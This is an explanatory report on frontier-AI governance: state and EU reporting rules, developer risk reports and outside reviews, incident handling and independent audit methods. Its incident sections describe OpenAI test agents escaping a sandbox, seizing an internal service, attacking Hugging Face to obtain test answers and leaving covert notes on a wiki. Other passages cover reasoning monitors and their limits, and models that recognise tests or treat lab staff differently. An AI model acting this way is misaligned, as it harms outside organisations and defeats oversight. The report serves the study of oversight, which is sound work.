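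These duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

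SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Two dosing injuries a year would not qualify. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU's definition is broader and includes rights violations and environmental harm. A company that reuses its Californian assessment in Europe may therefore leave out risks that the Code covers.

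### Developers' own risk reports

Some companies have also set schedules voluntarily. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies gave little or no indication of how often they would test.

Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what the safeguards achieve and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. One is that its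 models probably lack strong covert abilities. The report also lists reasons the claims might be wrong, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Outside review of these reports has become more thorough within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

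Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because automated research could make every other danger arrive sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even though the risk was low, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerns and later than a quarterly schedule would have required.

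Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing.

Successive reports are also hard to compare because the thresholds change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the August report lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A model could end up on the other side of a threshold because Anthropic changed the threshold. Readers can check for this in the marked-up copies of recent revisions that Anthropic publishes.

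### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

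Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments are feasible, at least in writing. Scores for keeping an assessment current were especially low. The medians and total weights below are calculated from the scores and weights that Stelling and colleagues publish.

| What they scored | Share of total score | Highest score | Median |
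| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking that safeguards still work | 5% | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 11.5% |
| Finding new risks after release | 1.25% | 63% (Meta) | 7.5% |
| Whole framework | 100% | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% |

Six companies scored 10% or less for checking their safeguards, and nine scored that low for finding new risks. The search for new risks carries so little weight that a company could ignore it completely and lose little more than one point. These rows are more useful than the overall ranking to someone who cares mainly about what happens after release.

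Some promises have become weaker. Google DeepMind's earlier framework listed sources for its monitoring, including misuse incidents and continued testing, and said the company would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. The next version mentioned only "post-market monitoring" and said the company might update the safety case if it thought this necessary. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. The Code's change records and SB 53's published justifications should make it harder for companies to leave such revisions unexplained.

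The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It also scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The study is good evidence that outsiders could not have held most of these companies to a clear standard, but it can't show which company manages risk best.

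### The dispute over putting numbers on catastrophes

None of the 12 companies stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.

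Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk limit still has one implied by its choice of safeguards, but nobody else can examine it. If the limit is public, outsiders can see when the company relaxes it. Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August report uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 40% and another 15%. If a catastrophe requires three independent steps that are each somewhat unlikely, the first reader would put its probability at 6.4% and the second at about 0.3%.

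The argument against this is that nobody has the data needed. Cohere left out some of the most extreme risks partly because studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The 3/*n* bound helps little, because a few years without an incident cannot distinguish a yearly chance of one in ten from one in a million. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Fixed rules may also misdirect effort. The person who led the work on the policy's third version writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

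An estimate can also look far more precise than it is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for such wide ranges, is about 1 in 3,200. If the company's limit is 1 in 1,000, it may release the model if it uses the geometric mean but not if it uses the ordinary average.

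This is a strong reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to calculate the risk. The pharmacists' reference work cuts the invented provider's dosing risk tenfold whether 10% or 30% of users follow advice without checking, so the provider can compare safeguards without knowing the total risk. Experts who estimate each step separately can also find out where they disagree and which test might settle it. For a catastrophe, an honest estimate will often be a range that includes the limit. The company then can't say it has shown that the risk is acceptable, and under the Code's safety margin it should plan for the upper end of the range.

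## Reporting incidents and correcting their causes

With its new safeguards, the invented provider expected one serious dosing injury in 23 years. Suppose one happens in the first year. On 1 October a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the assistant answers with four times the right dose, and the child ends up in hospital. The parent writes to the provider on 6 October.

### From a complaint to a tested correction

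The provider should contain the problem without waiting to find the cause. It can switch off dosing answers within minutes and refer the 3,000 people a day who ask for them to a pharmacist. Before restoring an older version, staff should save the conversation, the model version, the filter settings and that day's copy of the reference work, because restoring may overwrite the settings that caused the error.

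They then find that the reference work lists this medicine by its daily total, which parents should split into four doses. The assistant gave the total as a single dose. An engineer could write a rule for this medicine in ten minutes, but 60 other entries have the same layout, and the assistant may misread any of them. A gap in the tests also let the error through, as none of the 500 dosing questions covered a medicine with this layout.

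The engineers change the way the assistant reads these entries. To test the correction, a pharmacist writes 300 questions about all 61 medicines and keeps them from the engineers, who might otherwise fix only the answers to those questions. The provider also repeats its old tests, in case the change has broken something else. If the assistant gets all 300 right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. The provider then adds the new questions to its permanent test set.

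The injury should also change the risk assessment. The chance of at least one injury in the first year was about 4% if the estimate of 0.044 a year was right, and about 33% if the pessimistic figure of 0.4 a year was right. The injury was therefore almost eight times as likely under the pessimistic figure. One event isn't enough to show which figure is right, but the manager who accepted the risk should revise the estimate substantially towards the higher one.

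### Who has to report, and how soon

A serious incident is an event harmful enough that a law or code requires someone to report it. The invented provider's general-purpose assistant is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the reporting duty falls on its supplier, which has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Because the supplier may not know that anyone was hurt, Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents, and to look for incidents in sources such as press and police reports.

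| Rule | First report due | Clock starts when the company | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, Commitment 9 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware of its model's involvement | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | becomes aware of the incident | In practice, December 2027 |
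| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or of facts that make one reasonably likely | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Probably 72 hours | probably as in New York | January 2027 |

Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company has considerable control over when the 60 days begin. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes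 this as a duty to report what is known.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed, so it will probably have no practical effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover the separate duty on general-purpose models, so the supplier has to rely on the Code and the Commission's reporting template.

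The American laws apply to developers of frontier models, so they could cover the supplier but not the invented provider. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that where the Californian and New York laws differed, Illinois generally chose the more robust version, which suggests that its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. All three states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can fine it up to $3 million for a repeat. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

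### When the clock starts

All these deadlines depend on when a company knew something, and companies usually learn about an incident in stages. Suppose a support worker at the invented provider files the parent's email as an ordinary complaint. A pharmacist confirms the wrong dose on 20 October, and the provider tells its supplier on 22 October. The supplier's 15 days would end on 6 November, 36 days after the injury. By then, the provider would have lost the conversation if it deletes conversations after 30 days and nobody had saved this one.

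If the assistant were a high-risk system, the provider would have its own deadline under Article 73. That would be 21 October if the company became aware when the email arrived, or 4 November if it became aware when the pharmacist confirmed the error.

A later starting point gives a company time to check its facts but also a reason to investigate slowly. The Code limits this by covering cases where a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. People can still disagree about when a suspicion becomes reasonable. A provider can at least record when each person learned of an incident. It can also give its support staff a short list of words, such as "hospital", and have them send any complaint containing one straight to the incident team.

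### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents escaped their sandbox and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

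The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging notes with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they advise that the test need not stop |
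| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
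| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contained it itself, and reported it to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. Even by that account, it did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after the announcement.

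It is less clear when regulators heard about the incidents. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had reported their incidents privately before the public knew. This evidence is weak and does not include the dates of the reports.

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, and OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. But by 5 July it knew that its agents had taken control of one of its own systems. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that until then the known damage was confined to its own research systems.

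Hugging Face first said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the data included five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. OpenAI's more detailed report states that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI published it 36 days after its first announcement, and by then other AI executives had publicly demanded more information (Fortune, 2026).

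During the investigation at Hugging Face, staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They switched to a model they could run on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company, and in hours did what would usually take days. Other companies could prepare for their requests being blocked in the same way.

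### Why the first correction failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and replaced the exposed credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents got out by another route. The company had repaired the damage its staff could see but had not changed what led the agents to escape.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, and training had rewarded some of them for similar cheating. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could exchange notes, so wiping the notes did not remove what it had learned. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that fixing a particular weakness is no longer enough, because developers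 also have to ask whether a system can return to the same bad state by another route. OpenAI could have tested its correction by running the same agents under close watch, with a person ready to stop them, before resuming the full test.

OpenAI also communicated poorly. The June responders had recognised that agents were leaving one another messages, but the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know how important this was. A better incident log might have helped them, but it would not have been enough in June, when staff understood much of what was happening and still let the test continue.

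When an alert is severe enough to page staff, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt more legitimate research, and staff may come to resent it if most alerts are false. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected systems, shut down the research model and restricted internet access.

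Another change is wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company improved the monitor after the incident, using the kinds of behaviour seen in it. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied, and would count false alarms on ordinary runs. Küsters doubts that such a monitor can give useful alerts across millions of runs. This is the base-rate problem, in which false alarms can outnumber real ones because incidents are rare.

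Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic is involved because its Claude model also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies. It sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient,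 according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased and the test was internal. If so, the law has a serious gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards turned off.

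On the other side, Stanciuc's report mentions that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 to the public, so the exemption might cover the research model but not everything that happened. OpenAI could answer that the agents ran a test configuration no customer could buy.

The Code may cover more incidents than the Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the Code's introduction, includes development before release. But the Code is voluntary, so a company could argue that it can't break the law by failing to do something the law never required. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the safest course for a developer is to report an escape from a test as it would an incident involving a released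 model.

### What near-miss reporting needs

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the Code, signatories should use near misses when looking for new risks and include relevant patterns of them in serious-incident reports, but they don't have to report each one separately.

OpenAI has already had a case close to this line. For two months, its agents used a disused German wiki to pass messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. It also sent a report to the Commission, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the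 event may not have met the Act's definition, because nobody has shown that it caused serious harm. Yet it involved the same behaviour as the Hugging Face attack, so other developers had good reason to want to know about it early.

Near misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. Before the invented provider added the reference work, its assistant gave about six dangerously wrong dosing answers a day, but these led to only about 2.2 serious injuries a year, or roughly one injury for every 1,000 near misses. The reference work was supposed to cut both tenfold. Near misses would fall from about 180 a month to 18, and staff could see that drop at once if they found all of them, or even a steady 10%. Confirming the improvement from injuries would take years.

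Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report near misses and mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what others can learn from the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

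The EU's arrangement for AI lacks that separation, because the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules, and the Commission can impose fines. The Code says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it offers no immunity. The Office must keep company secrets confidential, which should make companies more willing to report, but their competitors may then repeat the same mistakes. An AI version of the aviation system would need an independent body to receive reports, protection for honest mistakes, and a way to publish the lessons without giving attackers instructions. It would also need agreement on what to report. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters.

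Nobody has yet shown by measurement that incident reporting makes AI safer. Even in aviation, reporting can't explain all of the improvement in safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The Hugging Face case offers some evidence of how reporting could help. Because Hugging Face had investigated and announced the break-in, OpenAI's staff could compare the credentials they had found with the stolen ones and work out that both companies were studying the same attack. Aviation practice also supports Küsters's point about testing, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

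### Why incident databases undercount

Public databases fill some of the gap left by confidential reports. The best known are the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both draw mainly on news coverage, so they usually miss incidents that journalists haven't reported.

Suppose people notice half of all harmful errors and recognise AI as the cause of half of those. They tell a journalist about one in ten of the errors they recognise, and journalists publish stories about one in five of those. An incident database compiled from news stories would then contain 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5% of the harmful errors. If journalists became more interested in AI and published two in five, the number of recorded incidents would double with no change in the amount of harm. The trend in recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence of whether AI is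 becoming more dangerous. Such databases are much more useful for finding kinds of failure that a company has not thought to test for.

A provider can estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two separate lists of them. Suppose customers report 40 dangerous dosing answers in a month, a staff search of the logs finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The staff search found a quarter of the cases that customers reported. If it also found a quarter of all cases, there were about 200 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so the provider missed about 120. The true number is probably higher, because customers and staff both tend to find the obvious errors. For example, a parent who gives a child the wrong dose may never realize it if the child recovers by morning, and so may not report it.

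## How an independent audit is carried out

A provider that estimates how many incidents it missed may get the number wrong, or prefer the method that gives the lowest estimate. An independent auditor can check such claims. But companies use the word "audit" for several different products, and some of these audits would have missed every problem the invented provider had this year.

### What companies sell as an audit

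SOC 2 is an American reporting format in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls, mainly those for security. A control is a safeguard or routine, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also say whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

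Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 means a certification body has examined how a company manages its AI work and found that it meets the standard. The body returns every year for a shorter surveillance visit. Other assurance products cover a model, a company's promises or the company as a whole. The table shows how each of these applies to the invented provider or its supplier.

| Product | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
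| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | On 1 March the company had a suitable rule for approving changes | Whether anyone followed the rule |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | From January to June engineers followed the rule, apart from any listed exceptions | Whether the approved changes were safe |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a process for finding and treating AI risks | Whether its assistant gives good answers |
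| Outside model evaluation | One version of a model got certain results on certain tests | Whether customers get that version, and what the company does with the results |
| Check against the company's own safety framework | The company did what it promised | Whether it promised enough |
| Whole-company audit | The main safety and security claims hold across the company's models, computers and decisions | Whatever the auditor could not see |

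In a Type 2 examination, the accountants might have recorded no exception for the engineer's loosening of the filter in June. If a colleague approved the change, the control worked, and they had no reason to check whether the filter still stopped harmful requests. A check against a safety framework has a similar weakness. The highest score Stelling and colleagues gave a framework was 34%, so a company could keep every commitment in its framework and still leave a lot undone.

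At the end of 2025, AI developers mostly bought narrower forms of assurance, namely SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and outside tests of particular abilities, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of assurance over a developer's controls as a whole, or over whether it followed its own safety framework.

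Some sellers combine a governance review with simulation testing. LRQA, an assurance firm, describes a pilot in which it reviewed the AI governance of the company Krew while another firm, Coval, ran more than 5,000 simulations of Krew's AI agent. The advertised error rate was below 0.1%, or fewer than five errors in 5,000. LRQA's review gave limited assurance, which normally means that the reviewer found no sign of a serious problem. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to state that the claim is right. LRQA's assurance was about governance, so a customer should not read it as an endorsement of Coval's error rate.

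Even the assessors' own labels differ. According to an undated notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything. Yet Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. There was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026, as Krywko (2026) reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

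### Why auditors should look beyond the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one. An unreleased research model did most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face, and an audit limited to the models OpenAI sold would not have covered it.
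- The settings differ from those the auditor tested, or change afterwards.
- Parts that look safe separately do harm together. The invented provider's new model and loosened filter did far more damage in combination than either did alone.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves its model weights or research exposed.

They therefore want auditors to study a developer's models and systems, its governance, and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because a developer that can't account for its computing power may have trained or run a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

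### Agreeing the scope and getting access

Suppose the invented provider hires an auditor in December to examine two claims. One is that over the past 12 months its engineers tested every change before release. The other is that the assistant now gets no more than 0.4% of dosing questions wrong.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a test. If putting ten questions to an old model is enough, the June filter change passes. A stricter criterion would require running all 1,000 harmful requests from March on the model in use on the day of the change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's choices. They also recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone knows the results. The auditor should still be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

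An auditor can have one of three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets the auditor send requests and read the answers. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Black-box access is enough to test the dosing claim, but the auditor needs access to the provider's records and staff to check the claim about testing changes.

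Documents alone may be of little use to an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

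A company can protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored computers. But the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The invented provider can't give auditors access to its supplier's records unless its contract with the supplier allows this, and many contracts probably don't. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined companies' AI contracts and found limited evidence of specific terms on audit rights or model updates.

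### Sampling the records

The provider's ticket system, where engineers log their work, lists 1,200 changes for the year. The auditor has no time to check them all, so draws 59 at random and finds proper test results for every one. If 5% of the changes had gone untested, the chance of drawing 59 tested ones would be

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes went untested. With 58 records, the chance of finding no untested changes if 5% had gone untested would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/*n* bound on unseen harms.

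An upper limit of 5% still allows for 60 untested changes out of 1,200. If 1% of changes went untested, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them only about 45% of the time. A single exception in the sample raises the upper limit to nearly 8%, and the auditor would need 93 records with only one exception to bring it back down to 5%.

The calculation holds only if the records are true and the sample is drawn at random from a complete list. Suppose the servers recorded 1,300 changes, but engineers made 100 of them in a hurry, without tickets or tests. Every ticket the auditor draws will pass, even though 7.7% of the changes were untested. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check that the list is complete before sampling, by comparing a company's inventory of models with its training logs, code repositories and deployment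 systems.

A record can also be false without anybody lying. If a change ticket has a box marked "tested" and engineers tick it out of habit, the auditor can't infer the failure rate from 59 ticked boxes. The auditor should ask for the test output and check that its date and model version match the change.

Random sampling is a poor way to find one disastrous change. A random sample of 59 of the 1,200 records has about a 5% chance of including the June filter change. The auditor should therefore also examine every change to the filter, perhaps 25 a year. These don't count towards the 59, because the auditor did not choose them at random.

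### Interviews and repeated tests

Interviews can reveal practices that tickets don't record. For example, an engineer might mention that on busy days people run the short test and tick the box for the full one. Speaking to several people separately helps, as does asking them to demonstrate their last change instead of describing the procedure.

For the dosing claim, the auditor starts by repeating the provider's test. Staff had asked 500 questions and found two wrong answers. The auditor puts the same questions to the live assistant through an ordinary customer account and finds 12 wrong answers, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The results differ because staff had tested a copy of the service that always waits for the pharmacists' reference work, while the live assistant answers from memory when the reference work is slow to respond.

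Auditors need to write some of their own test questions, because repeating a provider's test can't show whether the test was any good. An auditor who repeated the provider's original 500 questions in September would have missed the fault behind the October injury, because none of those questions covered it.

Auditors may also need to hide who they are. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that advanced models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people they identified as AI lab employees. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

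Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Each is right about what the other's method misses, so an auditor probably has to read some real conversations and also test the model in invented situations that haven't come up yet.

### From draft report to follow-up

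The auditor sends the provider a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The provider's pharmacist shows that two of the 12 answers follow new dosing guidance, and the auditor changes the figure to 10. The provider then asks the auditor to replace "2%, or five times the claimed rate" with "a small number". The auditor should refuse because this request is about the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording a company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

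The public version of an audit report may have to leave out trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Auditors can best protect readers by stating whether the omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also gives the dates of the assessment, 16 February to 16 March, so readers know what period the findings describe.

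In the final report, the auditor should set out the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. For the invented provider, the auditor rejects the claim about testing because 100 changes had no ticket or test, and the claim about dosing because the error rate is about 2%.

Auditors should also follow up on their findings. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, they check that each corrective action addresses a particular finding, that the responsible managers have approved it, and that the company has retested any model it corrected, including under attack where relevant. At the next audit, they check whether the company resolved the earlier findings and whether independent auditors confirmed this. If the provider configures its servers to reject any change without a ticket, the auditor could return after three months,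 compare the two lists again and try to make a change without a ticket.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An independent audit based on three weeks of black-box tests deserves less trust than one based on a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | Readiness |
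| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests; document review; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Repeating internal tests; extensive simulated attacks; checking that audited and deployed models match | Sloppiness; selective use of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
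| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; accounts of computing power | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separately chosen teams, including sites at short notice | Hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

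The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but assumes that the areas examined are typical and that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment is sound. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Even an AAL-4 audit might miss a new way of cheating that no inspector has thought of.

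Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 goes beyond what AAL-1 requires. Whether METR's work reaches AAL-2 will depend on how long it lasts and how much of the company it covers.

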